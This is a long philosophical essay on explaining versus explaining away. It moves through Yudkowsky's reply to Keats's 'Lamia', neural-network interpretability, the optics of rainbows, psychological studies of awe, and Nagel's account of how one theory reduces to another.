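# Explaining versus explaining away: reductive explanation, neural networks and what they do

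## What is the difference between explaining and explaining away?

A reductive explanation accounts for a thing or a regularity by its parts and how they interact. Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and nobody concluded from this that gases have no temperature. But once people understood what makes noises in mines, they stopped believing that gnomes live there. When an explanation leads people to conclude that something they believed in does not exist, philosophers call the conclusion elimination. Much of the argument about minds, and lately about AI systems that people describe as planning, believing or being afraid, is over whether to expect explanations to preserve these mental states, as with temperature, or eliminate them, as with gnomes.

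In his poem "Lamia" (1819), John Keats listed examples of explaining and explaining away together. At a wedding feast in the poem, the philosopher Apollonius stares at the bride, a serpent in a woman's shape, until she vanishes. Shortly before this, the narrator complains that philosophy, a word that then covered natural science, will "Empty the haunted air, and gnomed mine" and "Unweave a rainbow".

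Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, replied in a March 2008 essay that the rainbow does not belong on the list. People have stopped believing in spirits in the air and gnomes in the mine, but they can still see a rainbow after a shower. Science explained the rainbow, but it explained the gnomes away. Unlike the philosopher's stare in the poem, which destroys somebody, science destroyed only a belief about mines, since the gnomes never existed.

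### Tracing a belief to its causes

A little earlier, in *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008), Yudkowsky had given a test for telling the two cases apart. It replaces a question such as "Why is there a lake in this desert?" with "Why do I think there is a lake in this desert?" The first has no answer if there is no lake, but the second always has one, because the belief itself has causes. One then traces those causes back and checks whether the lake is among them.

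Yudkowsky's example is his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes it because he sees socks, and he sees them because his retina sends certain signals to his visual cortex. The retina sends those signals because light in a certain pattern falls on it. The light has that pattern because it bounced off the socks, so the socks are part of the causal chain behind his belief. When a traveller sees a lake in a mirage, the chain also runs back through cortex and retina to light, but that light came from the sky and bent as it passed through the hot air above the sand, so the chain includes no lake.

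Somebody has to understand the links, or the test becomes too easy to pass. "I believe in free will because I have free will" is a chain with a single link, and Yudkowsky responds by asking what in the brain detects free will and how. One reader made the same demand of his sock story, which skips the step at which a brain recognises socks, in any colour, rotated or half hidden. The reader found that step very mysterious. The gap is real but does little to weaken the verdict. If the socks come off, the belief soon goes too, which is good evidence that the socks belong in the chain even though a link in the middle is unexplained.

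Explaining away undermines the evidence for a thing without showing that the thing does not exist. The mirage removes the traveller's reason to believe in a lake, but there could still be a lake behind the next dune. To conclude that the thing does not exist, one needs the further premise that no other evidence supports it. Hardly anyone disputes that premise about gnomes, but in debates about mental states it is often the point at issue.

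Yudkowsky also applied the test to an old objection to reductionism. According to the objection, if thoughts are merely molecules in motion, then so is the thought that reductionism is true, and nobody has a reason to listen to it. He thinks the mistake is in the word "merely". A complete physical account of how somebody reached a conclusion can include the evidence and the inferences behind it, just as the account of the sock belief includes the socks. An account would discredit the conclusion if it showed that the evidence played no part.

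### Levels in the map

Yudkowsky thinks people who put rainbows in the same category as gnomes hear "there are no fundamental rainbows" as "there are no rainbows". This diagnosis rests on a claim about levels, which he illustrated in *Reductionism* (2008) with a Boeing 747. An engineer's computer model of the aeroplane includes wings, airflow and lift, but no quarks. A physicist could in principle describe the same aeroplane using only elementary particle fields and forces, but nobody has the computing power to do so. He argues that the aeroplane itself has no levels. People use models with several levels because they cannot handle the full detail, and then they mistake the levels for a feature of reality.

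The physicist's description of the aeroplane would never mention wings, but it would contain all the facts about them, and someone who studied it for long enough could work out where they were. The wings are still real, since the aeroplane would fall out of the sky without them. In *Reductive Reference* (2008), Yudkowsky says that the wings exist implicitly in the physics, and he insists that implicit existence is a kind of existence.

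He compares a word like "snow" or "hand" to a promissory note. Speakers cannot say which arrangements of particles the word covers, but they sort the cases well enough to expect that a fairly simple boundary exists. The note is worthless if no cluster of things in the world matches the word, if the features people ascribe to the thing contradict one another, or if the word makes sense but nothing it describes exists. Any of these would be a reason to say that hands do not exist, but the fact that hands consist of smaller things is not.

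Readers pressed Yudkowsky on his claim that the territory has a single level. One asked how anybody knows that there is a most basic level. Another raised what looks like a harder problem. If higher-level things exist only in maps, then so does the mind that makes the maps, but a mind can hardly exist only in its own representations. Yudkowsky could reply that minds exist implicitly in the physics, as wings do. He does grant that his beliefs about his own beliefs are promissory notes like the rest, and he calls this position self-consistent rather than circular. Whether this is enough depends on what higher-level descriptions add to a description of the parts, which philosophers have debated at length. The rainbow example does not depend on settling that debate, since someone who thinks the world itself has many levels can still agree that it contains rainbows and no gnomes.

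### Was this fair to Keats?

Several readers thought not. In a follow-up, *Fake Reductionism* (2008), Yudkowsky offered the guess that Keats could not have sketched why a rainbow is an arc or why it appears only with the Sun behind the viewer, and had perhaps just heard that science had explained rainbows. As evidence, Yudkowsky mentioned that Keats and his friends once drank a toast of "confusion to the memory of Newton".

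The painter Benjamin Haydon, who gave the dinner, told the story differently. In his account the essayist Charles Lamb, by then very merry, berated Haydon for putting Newton's head in a painting. Lamb and Keats agreed that Newton had destroyed the poetry of the rainbow, and the company drank to Newton's health "and confusion to mathematics". *Haydon & the Immortal Dinner*, from Mapping Keats's Progress, dates the evening to 28 December 1817. The episode reads like a joke among friends, and it is poor evidence of what Keats knew about optics.

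Commenters on *Fake Reductionism* made a similar point about the poem, reading it as Keats playing with a familiar trope for poetic effect. If his complaint was about lost wonder, his list is consistent, because an explanation could spoil the charm of real things as easily as imaginary ones, whether or not it spoils the rainbow's. Another commenter defended the philosophers Yudkowsky calls anti-reductionists, saying they know that taking things apart is useful but dispute that a complex system is nothing but the sum of its parts. The fact that the rainbow still exists after being explained does not settle that dispute. Yudkowsky denied that he was attacking a straw man, since a web search for objections to materialism had turned up the molecules-in-motion argument almost at once. It seems right that this argument is common and that the distinction between explaining and explaining away refutes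 it, but the distinction does not answer better arguments.

### Three outcomes

Testing whether a thing is among the causes of a belief requires already knowing what would count as that thing. A commenter on *Righting a Wrong Question* made this point about free will, saying that people cannot begin to answer the question or dismiss it until they settle what the phrase refers to.

Another commenter there proposed a meaning of free will taken from the courtroom, under which a thief acts freely if reasons, threats or incentives could have led him to do something else, but a kleptomaniac whom nothing deters does not. Free will in that sense is very probably among the causes of the belief in it, because people see each other respond to threats and arguments every day. Somebody else may use "free will" to mean a choice that no earlier event caused, and will find no such choice in the same chain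 of causes. The two can agree about every step in the chain and still disagree about whether it includes free will.

Science seems to have clearly explained rainbows and explained away gnomes because nearly everybody agrees on what the words mean. For someone who believed the rainbow was Bifrost, the bridge of Norse myth, optics would explain the bridge away. A miner who used "gnome" to mean only whatever knocks in the walls could accept that gnomes are creaking timber and still say they exist.

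An explanation can keep, correct or remove a description. It *keeps* the description when the thing exists and what people ordinarily say of it is true, as with the rainbow. It *corrects* the description when the thing exists but part of what people said of it was false. For example, an almanac can predict the minute of sunrise, but sunrise happens because the Earth turns, not because the Sun climbs. It *removes* the description when the thing doesn't exist, as with the gnomes and the lake. It is difficult to separate correction from removal because that depends on how much of what people say using a word can be false before the word stops referring to anything, and philosophers have proposed rival criteria for this.

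### Neural networks and interpretability

When people describe an AI system as adding, planning or being afraid, the explanation that might keep, correct or remove the description is an account of an artificial neural network. Such a network is a very large calculation made up of small, simple steps. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ puts out

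a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice of f leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and b set to zero, the total is −2 and the unit puts out 0. Change the second weight to 1 and it puts out 4.

A unit's output is a number called its *activation*. Engineers arrange units in *layers*, and in the simplest design each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In ordinary use, the activations change with each input but the weights stay the same.

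A language model is a network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers update each list using information from other tokens. The network then gives a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

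Nobody chooses the weights by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), researchers start with random values for the weights and constants, of which a large model can have billions or even trillions, and have the model predict the next word in snippets of real text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the values to make the right answer slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Companies usually then train the model further on example conversations and on tasks scored by a person or a program. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can do by watering and weeding with no idea how the plant works.

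Interpretability research tries to find out how the network works from its weights and activations. Researchers call it mechanistic when it looks for the parts that cause the behaviour. They can read every weight and record every activation, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. But these numbers alone explain little, and they don't let anyone predict what the model will do with a new prompt. So researchers also intervene, just as someone might pull off the socks to see whether the belief goes away. They overwrite an activation and see what happens to the output, or they record activations while the model processes one prompt and paste them in while it processes another.

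Such experiments have located where a model stores certain facts, but Quanta Magazine also reports that they can mislead. Researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when strong evidence places the concept in a different part. Some models contain many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. When researchers switch off a component, others sometimes take over its job, so an experimenter who sees no change in the output could wrongly conclude that the component did nothing.

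### What, how and in what material

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, held that understanding a device that processes information requires answering questions at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what material the procedure runs in. When somebody presses 7 + 5 on a pocket calculator, it computes the sum. The procedure might be to convert the numbers to binary and add them column by column, carrying where necessary. The material is a silicon chip, although brass gears can also add and carry.

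An answer at one level settles little about the others. Suppose a second device looks up sums in a stored table that ends at 99 + 99, instead of calculating them. It would match the calculator on every small problem but fail at 100 + 100, so a person who tried only small problems could not tell the two apart. Smith and Vul (2014) describe the same limit in psychology. Someone using a model at Marr's computational level can specify a person's goals, prior knowledge and available information without taking a position on how the mind gets from these to a choice.

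Marr's levels are different questions about one device, unlike quarks and wings, which differ in size. Answering the question about procedure can correct a description of what the device does. On some cheap calculators, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 comes to 0.9999999. "It divides" is nearly right, but the calculator keeps only so many digits and drops the rest, and someone who knows this can predict where the description will fail.

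Engineers understand the chips that run a language model and have a record of every weight, and anybody can look at the model's outputs. But engineers mostly don't know the procedure the model uses to produce those outputs. Interpretability researchers have to study that procedure to find out whether a model that gives correct sums is adding or looking up the answers.

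## What becomes of the rainbow and its beauty once it is explained?

Around 1300, Qutb al-Din in Persia and Theodoric in Freiberg understood that a rainbow forms when sunlight bends and reflects inside single raindrops. They could not explain why so much of the light comes back at one particular angle. René Descartes worked that out in 1637 by tracing rays through a drop one after another, and a few lines of calculus now give the same answer.

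### A ray through a raindrop

Sunlight enters a round drop and bends, reflects once off the back, and bends again as it leaves. Suppose a ray meets the surface at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the water at a smaller angle r. Snell's law of refraction connects the two:

sin i = n sin r,

where n is the refractive index, about 4/3 for water. The ray turns by i − r on the way in, by 180° − 2r at the back of the drop and by i − r again on the way out. Its total change of direction is therefore

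D = 180° + 2i − 4r.

A ray that hits the drop dead centre goes straight back towards the Sun, so D is 180°. For rays that strike further from the centre, D falls, reaches a lowest value and then rises again. At the lowest value a tiny increase in i makes no difference to D, which means that r must be growing exactly half as fast as i. Snell's law turns this condition into 2 cos i = n cos r. Square both sides, use Snell's law once more to get rid of r, and the result is

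cos²i = (n² − 1)/3.

With n = 4/3, this gives i ≈ 59.4°, r ≈ 40.2° and D ≈ 138°. Jackson (1999), in *From Alexander of Aphrodisias to Young and Airy*, writes the same condition as sin²i = (4 − n²)/3. Light turned by 138° comes back at 42° to the incoming rays, so a viewer sees it 42° from the point directly opposite the Sun.

The lowest value of D matters because light concentrates there. A ray that arrives at 10° turns by 170.1°, and one that arrives at 20° turns by 160.5°, so those ten degrees of incoming light spread over nearly ten degrees of sky. But every ray that arrives between 55° and 65° turns by between 138.0° and 138.7°. About 15 per cent of the sunlight that strikes the drop arrives in that range. Most of it escapes at the surfaces, and by Jackson's formulas only about 5 per cent of it completes the route, but that part leaves in nearly the same direction.

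Physicists call a concentration of this kind a *caustic*. The bright wavy lines on the floor of a swimming pool are caustics too. *Deconstructing rainbows*, a Physics World review of a book by Raymond Lee and Alastair Fraser, points out that a single ray can only bend and bounce, so only a family of rays can have a caustic.

The same geometry explains the bow's shape. A viewer gets the extra light from every drop that lies 42° from the point opposite the Sun, where the shadow of the viewer's head falls. Those directions form a circle, and the ground usually hides the lower part. So the Sun has to be behind the viewer, and when it is higher than about 42°, someone on level ground sees no bow. Yudkowsky guessed that Keats could not have sketched this geometry on paper.

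The sky just outside the bow looks darker because no ray that reflects once can turn by less than 138°. Rays that reflect twice make a fainter secondary bow at about 51°, and they also send almost no light into the gap between the two bows. This dark band is named after Alexander of Aphrodisias, who headed the Lyceum in Athens around AD 200.

Descartes had no good account of the colours. Newton explained them when he realised that water's refractive index, n, differs slightly from colour to colour. Red light, with an n of about 1.331, is concentrated near 42.4°, and violet, at about 1.343, near 40.6°. A drop that sends red light to your eye sends its violet light over your head, so the red in a rainbow comes from higher drops than the violet.

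A real rainbow's colours are weaker than most people think. They overlap because the Sun is a disc, not a point, and light from outside the caustic mixes with them. Lee and Fraser measured several natural rainbows and found that their colours covered less than 5 per cent of the range a television screen can show.

### What waves add

The theory that light consists only of rays wrongly predicts that the bow is infinitely bright at exactly the turning point and that the size of the drops makes no difference. It also cannot explain the faint extra bows just inside the main one, now called supernumerary bows, which observers noticed as early as the 13th century.

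Thomas Young explained the bands inside the main bow in 1803. Pairs of rays, one on either side of the ray that turns least, leave the drop in the same direction after travelling slightly different distances. If light is a wave, the two can arrive in step and reinforce each other, or out of step and cancel. The difference in distance grows further inwards from the main bow, so bright and dim bands alternate.

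George Airy worked out the brightness at every angle in the 1830s. Close to the bow it is proportional to the square of Ai(−η), where Ai is a function that Airy devised for the purpose and

η = (2k²a²/θ″)^(1/3) × (D − D₀).

Here a is the radius of the drop, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, D₀ is the lowest value of D, and θ″ (about 9.8 for water) measures how sharply D curves around its minimum. The function falls quickly toward zero outside the bow. Inside, it rises to a peak and then ripples, and each ripple is an extra bow.

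Airy found that the brightest part of the bow has a smaller radius than ray optics predicts (*Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes*, 2025). For red light and drops a third of a millimetre across, a size Young used, Jackson's figures put this peak about 0.8° inside the ray angle and the first extra bow another 1.7° further in. This solved the old puzzle of why observers had measured some rainbows at angles slightly different from the predicted one.

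Extra bows are rare even though the first should be 61 per cent as bright as the main peak. When drops have a radius of more than about 0.28 millimetres, the colours of the main bow cover the extra bows, and in a shower of mixed drop sizes the extra bows blur together. When the radius is below 0.05 millimetres, the colours overlap and form a white fogbow. Roy Bishop's photograph of a rainbow over Newton's birthplace at Woolsthorpe clearly shows an extra bow that Newton's theory could not explain.

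Physicists changed their minds about light several times while explaining the rainbow. Saatsi's *Realism and Explanatory Perspectives* lists the ideas they gave up: Descartes thought that light set particles of ether spinning, Newton that it consisted of particles of different sizes, and Young that it was a wave, like sound, in a fluid ether. Saatsi argues that their successors kept the knowledge of what depends on what. The bow's angle depends on the shape of the drops and their refractive index, and the spacing of the extra bows depends on drop size. Christiaan Huygens could calculate in 1652 that glass drops would make a bow at about 25°, and we can use his method without sharing his views about light.

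### Where is the rainbow?

The explanation doesn't give the rainbow a location. Two people standing side by side receive light from different drops, and each sees an arc centred on the shadow of their own head. The arc moves away from anyone who walks towards it. Even a viewer who stands still sees light from different drops from moment to moment, because the drops are falling. Painters have often shown the arch at a slant, but a rainbow can't be seen from the side.

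People who call each other to the window to see a rainbow usually mean that a coloured arc is visible in that part of the sky, which is true. A camera records the arc, and somebody who knows where the Sun is can predict where it will appear. Their belief also passes the test that Yudkowsky applied to his socks, because sunlight and raindrops at the right angle are among its causes. If "rainbow" meant an arch standing over a particular field, it would be right to conclude that there is no rainbow, only light, water and many people's separate impressions. The explanation therefore corrects anyone who believes that the bow stands somewhere, but it is still true to say "there is a rainbow".

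This answer also fits the mirage, which, like the rainbow, is an image that a camera can record and nobody can reach. Explaining it showed that there was no water, and so no lake, but a traveller who says "there is a mirage" is still as right as a person who says "there is a rainbow". So the rainbow is an easier case than its fame suggests. It survived explanation partly because hardly anyone who uses the word needs it to mean more than an appearance with a regular cause.

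### Do rainbows in general need rays?

Physicists who believe that light is a wave still talk about rays when they explain rainbows. The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman thinks they have to. In *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil?"* (2004), he starts by distinguishing the question of why a particular rainbow appeared from the question of why rainbows in general look so alike.

A physicist can calculate a particular rainbow from the wave equation and the facts about the drops and the sunlight. Gustav Mie solved the problem exactly for a perfect sphere in 1908. But every shower has its own mixture of drops, and the larger ones flatten into the shape of hamburger buns as they fall. Calculating the rainbow for each shower separately would not explain why the differences between showers matter so little.

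Batterman says that explaining why rainbows look alike requires studying what happens as the wavelength becomes very small compared with the drop. It is already small for red light and drops a third of a millimetre across, whose radius is about 240 wavelengths. As the ratio shrinks further, the light leaving the drop concentrates along certain lines, which form an envelope. Squashing the drop a little doesn't change the envelope's general form. The bright bands gather around the envelope, so drops of many shapes give much the same pattern. But the lines are rays and the envelope is a caustic, and both concepts come from ray theory. Batterman concludes that wave theory alone cannot explain why rainbows look alike, and that the explanation has to borrow from ray theory, which wave theory replaced.

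He adds that rays and waves fit together unusually badly. The equations of relativity turn smoothly into Newton's at low speeds, but in optics, once the wavelength is exactly zero, there are no waves left and the wave equation makes no sense. In *Theories between theories* (1995), he had argued that it is reasonable to recognise a third theory, "catastrophe optics", for the region in between. The physicist Michael Berry describes what one finds there as "wave fringes decorating ray singularities", a phrase Hooker quotes in *The Devil in the Details*, a review of Batterman's book of the same name.

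Gordon Belot, another philosopher of physics, disagreed. *Whose Devil?* (Belot 2003) argues that the mathematics of ray theory can be defined inside the mathematics of wave theory, and that only wave theory needs a physical interpretation. Belot imagines a mathematician who knows the wave equation but has never heard of optics. She can study small wavelengths, find the special lines and their envelope as features of the equation, and prove that the envelope withstands small disturbances. Somebody then tells her which quantity is the brightness of light, which conditions stand for sunlit drops and which disturbances stand for changes in the drops' shape. She can now explain why rainbows look alike without mentioning rays.

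Michael Redhead made a related objection in a review of the book, that Batterman had treated a piece of helpful mathematics as part of the physical world. Physicists often use mathematics that probably describes nothing, for example in gauge theories, and Redhead saw no reason to treat rays differently.

In reply, Batterman questioned the last step of Belot's story. He argued that to explain why squashing a drop leaves the pattern much the same, the mathematician must describe how the drop's shape affects the lines of concentrated light leaving it, and that she is then talking about rays. He also denied the charge that he believes rays exist. Zero wavelength is an idealisation and strictly false, but he thinks the explanation needs it. He compares it with a shock wave in a tube of gas. Physicists treat the gas as a continuous fluid, which shrinks the crowded region of the shock to a surface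 where their equations break down. Yet that surface governs how the gas on either side behaves.

Once Batterman grants that rays are not real, little disagreement about what exists seems to remain. Belot's mathematician can call her lines "rays" without losing anything, since she found them in the wave equation. Similarly, Hooker points out that someone can explain a sighting by saying that a cloud looked like a flying saucer, without believing in flying saucers. Batterman's distinction between two questions is easier to defend, because showing why most of the details make no difference is a separate achievement from running a calculation that includes them all.

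Saatsi takes a middle position. Mie's solution typically requires a computer to add several thousand terms, and a person reading the output cannot see what the spacing of the extra bows depends on. Later methods, which combine ideas about rays and waves, make this easy to see. Saatsi thinks these methods really do improve understanding for creatures like us, but add nothing about light beyond Maxwell's equations. A being with unlimited computing power might have no use for rays. Batterman could answer that even such a being would miss something if it only calculated one rainbow after another and never asked why they were alike. That seems right, but the being could ask, and Belot has described how it could find the answer within wave theory.

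### Did the beauty go?

Keats does not dispute any of this. He complains in "Lamia" that the "awful rainbow once in heaven", where "awful" means awe-inspiring, is now in "the dull catalogue of common things".

The biologist Richard Dawkins took the title of *Unweaving the Rainbow* (1998) from the poem and wrote the book in answer to it. Readers of his earlier books had told him that his view of the world drained the meaning from life. Dawkins replies that science gives people more to marvel at than it takes away. Newton's work splitting sunlight into a spectrum eventually led to the discovery of dark lines in the spectra of stars, which astronomers use to tell what the stars are made of. When people stop noticing how strange the world is, Dawkins blames habit, which he calls the "anaesthetic of familiarity", and recommends science as a cure.

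Yudkowsky extends his guess about Keats to other people who feel a loss when the rainbow is explained. He suggests that when they hear scientists have an explanation, they move the rainbow into a category they find boring, without gaining any understanding of it. In *Joy in the Merely Real* (2008), he adds that anyone who can only care about magical or inexplicable things will be disappointed, since whatever is real will turn out to follow rules.

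One commenter on *Fake Reductionism* pointed out that people can't switch wonder on and off. Gnomes and bridges to heaven enchant most of us without effort, and optics doesn't. Perhaps everyone who studied optics long enough would find it just as wonderful, but somebody would have to show this. A person can accept that Bifrost does not exist and still be sorry about it. I think this is a good reply. Dawkins and Yudkowsky make a strong case that wonder can survive an explanation, but they do not show that it always will.

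Another commenter brought up Mark Twain, who trained as a steamboat pilot. In *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), Twain wrote that once he had learned to read the river, he could no longer enjoy looking at it as he had before. He understood the river himself and had not merely heard that experts did. But he had learned to look for hazards, so a pretty ripple became a warning about a reef. He may have enjoyed the view less because his attention had shifted to hazards, rather than because an explanation had spoiled it.

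The plot of "Lamia" also offers a defence of Keats. Apollonius is right about the bride, but the bridegroom dies the night she vanishes. Keats shows a man losing everything he cared about because of a true account. If the lines about the rainbow are part of the same thought, Yudkowsky's guess about how much optics Keats knew is irrelevant.

On this reading the comparison still has a weak spot, because the bridegroom loved a woman who did not exist, while someone who loves the look of a rainbow can go on looking at it after the explanation, which doesn't change its arc or colours. But people also value things because of where they think they came from. Suppose a woman treasures a smooth stone because she believes her grandmother carved it. If she learns that a river shaped it, she loses her reason for treasuring it, even though the stone looks the same.

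Many people have valued rainbows in this second way. Lee and Fraser know of at least 150 myths about them, some friendly and some threatening. In the book of Genesis, God sets the bow in the clouds after the Flood as the sign of a promise. Optics undercuts the belief that each bow is a separate message, because a bow appears whenever the Sun and the drops are in the right positions. But God could still have chosen as a sign something that already existed or that follows natural laws, just as a wedding ring keeps its meaning when we know its chemistry. Whether the explanation takes away this kind of value depends on what the person believed about the rainbow's origin.

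### Experiments on explanation and awe

Philosophers have long worried about the loss of wonder. *Wonder, delusions and meaning* cites Wittgenstein as a critic of a culture that attends to causes and neglects meaning, and suggests that lightning and eclipses now inspire less awe than before. Psychologists have collected some evidence about such reactions.

Research on why strong feelings fade poses the most serious challenge to Dawkins. In *Explaining Away*, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) propose that when an event matters to people and they don't understand it, they pay attention to it, react emotionally, find an explanation and then calm down. By "explaining away" they mean that the event loses its emotional force, not that people stop believing it happened. Most psychologists had applied this idea to bad events, but Wilson and Gilbert think explanation shortens pleasure too.

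In one experiment, people watched an uplifting film about a real football player and then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Only some learned which account was true. Everyone was in a good mood at first, but a few minutes later those who didn't know were in a better mood than the others and reported having thought more about the accounts. Wilson and colleagues (2005), in *The pleasures of uncertainty*, found the same pattern in three settings, including one where people unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card with text that was either easy or hard to understand. People generally do not expect uncertainty to have this effect.

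Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The feeling of uncertainty intensifies affective reactions*, separated the feeling of not knowing from a lack of information. In four studies, they gave everyone the same information about film clips and had people repeat phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty. They proposed that feeling uncertain is enough to make pleasant events more pleasant. If so, this fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis rather well, because merely hearing that scientists have explained the rainbow could dull it for someone who has learned no optics. But the same mechanism should also affect people who do understand the optics, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't allow for.

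These experiments are only weak evidence about rainbows. They measured moods over minutes, and people learned a fact about somebody's life or the reason for a small gift, not how a beautiful thing works. Wilson and Gilbert also describe an exception that supports Dawkins, in which understanding gives people something new to react to. Training can help a wine taster notice flavours that a beginner misses, and a second reading can reveal new themes in a novel. Similarly, a person who knows about extra bows will look for them and see them on days when other people notice only the main rainbow.

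Familiarity could also cause some of the loss of awe that people blame on explanation. Ochadleus, Kirby and Scollon (2023), in *It's awe-fully unfamiliar*, showed 40 students natural scenes in virtual reality, and the students felt less awe at a scene they already knew, even though nobody had explained it to them. Religious ideas may also dull awe as much as scientific ones do. According to *The unaffordable and the sublime*, people with strong religious beliefs reported less awe in a study of reactions to views associated with spaceflight, perhaps because the experience already fit their picture of the world. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that feeling you already understand something can matter more than whether the understanding came from science.

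The experiment that comes closest to the case of the rainbow used the northern lights. The University of Rochester's *Does awe lead to greater interest in science?* describes how the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres randomly assigned 209 students to four groups. Three groups watched the aurora in virtual reality, and the fourth, a control group, watched a funny wildlife video. One of the aurora groups then saw a video explaining the aurora, one saw a video about tying knots, and one saw nothing further. The students who saw the knot video reported fewer positive emotions than the other three groups, so the explanation was at least better for their mood than the knot video. But McPhetres designed the study to find out whether an explanation would satisfy people's new interest in science. A proper test of Keats's complaint would show people the aurora or a rainbow again some weeks after the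 explanation, and compare their awe with that of people who had never heard it.

Other studies find that awe and scientific understanding often go together. *Awe as a Scientific Emotion* (2018) reports that people who are prone to awe tend to understand better how science works. *Spirituality of Science* (Preston, Coleman and Shin, 2023) found in three studies, with 1,197 people in total, that those who draw awe and meaning from scientific ideas also engage more with scientific information and remember it better. These findings count against the idea that knowing science makes people incapable of awe. They can't rule out that each explanation reduces awe a little, since people who feel a lot of awe may be more likely to take up science.

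Beauty that rests on appearance and value that rests on a supposed origin may also be harder to separate in practice than in argument. The psychologist Piercarlo Valdesolo found that awe makes people more inclined to believe in supernatural causes. He told Medical Xpress (2013) it was ironic that even sights such as the Grand Canyon, which people know to have natural causes, have this effect. So a thing's appearance can push people towards a belief about its origin, even after they have heard the explanation.

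Rainbows still move people. *Experiences of Awe and Gratitude and Related Triggers* reports that when researchers asked members of religious orders in Germany what inspired awe in them, one 55-year-old man named mountain tops, gardening and the appearance of a rainbow. He may have been moved by the rainbow's colours, its meaning in Genesis, or both.

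## When does a better theory remove the things the old one spoke of?

Anyone can see a rainbow without a theory of light, so nobody doubted that rainbows existed when physicists changed their minds about light, as they did several times. Phlogiston was different. Eighteenth-century chemists thought this substance escaped from things as they burned, and they believed in it only because it explained what they saw. Philosophers call something believed in for this reason a *posit*. A better theory may correct what people said about a posit or remove the posit altogether, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what determines which happens.

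### Deriving a gas law

Much of the argument starts from a model that Ernest Nagel set out in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On this model, one science reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. Nagel's main example is the law for an ideal gas,

pV = NkT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant.

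The derivation starts with molecules that obey Newton's laws and bounce off the walls of a box without losing energy. Suppose the box is a cube of side L, and a molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed v. When it bounces it gives the wall momentum 2mv, and it returns after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes with a force of mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V. Each of the N molecules contributes in this way, but only through its motion towards and away from that wall, which on average accounts for a third of its kinetic energy. If ē is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, the total comes to

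pV = (2/3)Nē.

This looks very like the gas law, but it doesn't mention temperature, and logic alone cannot introduce a term that is missing from the premises. The derivation needs a further statement to link the two vocabularies:

ē = (3/2)kT.

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the gas law. Nagel's two conditions for a reduction are that such links exist (*connectability*) and that the old laws then follow (*derivability*). At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the link implies that molecules have an average kinetic energy of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so nitrogen molecules typically travel at about 500 metres per second.

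The link between temperature and molecular energy can't come from the meaning of "temperature", because people who say that the milk is at 10°C are usually not talking about molecules. Nagel thinks that whether the link is a convention or a testable claim depends on how one presents the theory. If a thermometer is the only way to measure the molecules' energy, the link is a convention that nobody can test. But physicists can also calculate that energy from other measurements, such as a gas's viscosity, and then check whether it is proportional to the temperature. Redefining "temperature" as molecular energy would not remove the need for evidence, because someone would still have to show that temperature in the new sense corresponds to temperature in the old one.

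Deriving a single law from the kinetic theory, using a link chosen to make the derivation work, would be weak evidence for the theory. Nagel was impressed by how many other results the theory gave. If molecules have some size and attract one another, the same reasoning leads to van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. Physicists can also work out the number of molecules in a litre of gas from heat measurements, from the jiggling of small particles in a fluid and from the structure of crystals, and the answers agree.

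Temperature survives because the kinetic theory includes a quantity that rises and falls with the thermometer reading and obeys the laws physicists had already found. Molecular motion had always been among the causes of people's beliefs about hot and cold. Nagel expected headaches to survive too, and said that finding their physical and physiological conditions would explain them without showing them to be illusory. But his model of reduction guarantees this result. Old laws that follow from true premises are true, and the model's links pair each old term with something in the new theory. A reduction that fully meets Nagel's conditions can't eliminate anything, so we can't use the model to decide when elimination is right.

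Even temperature fits the model less neatly than textbooks suggest. In the Condensed Concepts blog post *What is temperature?* (2026), a writer who taught thermodynamics to undergraduates complains that students cling to the idea that temperature is average kinetic energy. In a piece of copper at room temperature, the electrons that carry current have about a hundred times more kinetic energy than the (3/2)kT this idea implies, because quantum mechanics stops them from all settling into low-energy states. Physicists' more general definition, based on how a system's entropy changes as it takes in energy, applies to gases, metals and radiation. Temperature is therefore a case of multiple realisation, in which different arrangements produce the same higher-level property.

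The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* reports that the philosopher Lawrence Sklar saw this as a problem for Nagel. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, reply that the supposed difficulties for Nagel's account either disappear when examined or raise real philosophical questions without refuting it. The dispute casts little doubt on whether temperature exists. Copper's electrons break the rule for gases, but nobody proposes that copper therefore has no temperature.

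### From retention to replacement

Old laws rarely follow exactly from new theories. Galileo held that a body falling near the ground has constant acceleration, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration drops by about 0.03 per cent for each kilometre of height. The two contradict each other, so deducing Galileo's law from Newton's theory requires an approximation.

Kenneth Schaffner's *Approaches to Reduction* (1967) therefore proposed a more general model, in which scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory from the new one. The corrected version must closely resemble the original, predict more accurately and show why the original worked as well as it did. Schaffner's example was the theory of how light reflects and bends at surfaces, which physicists had to adjust slightly before they could derive it from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.

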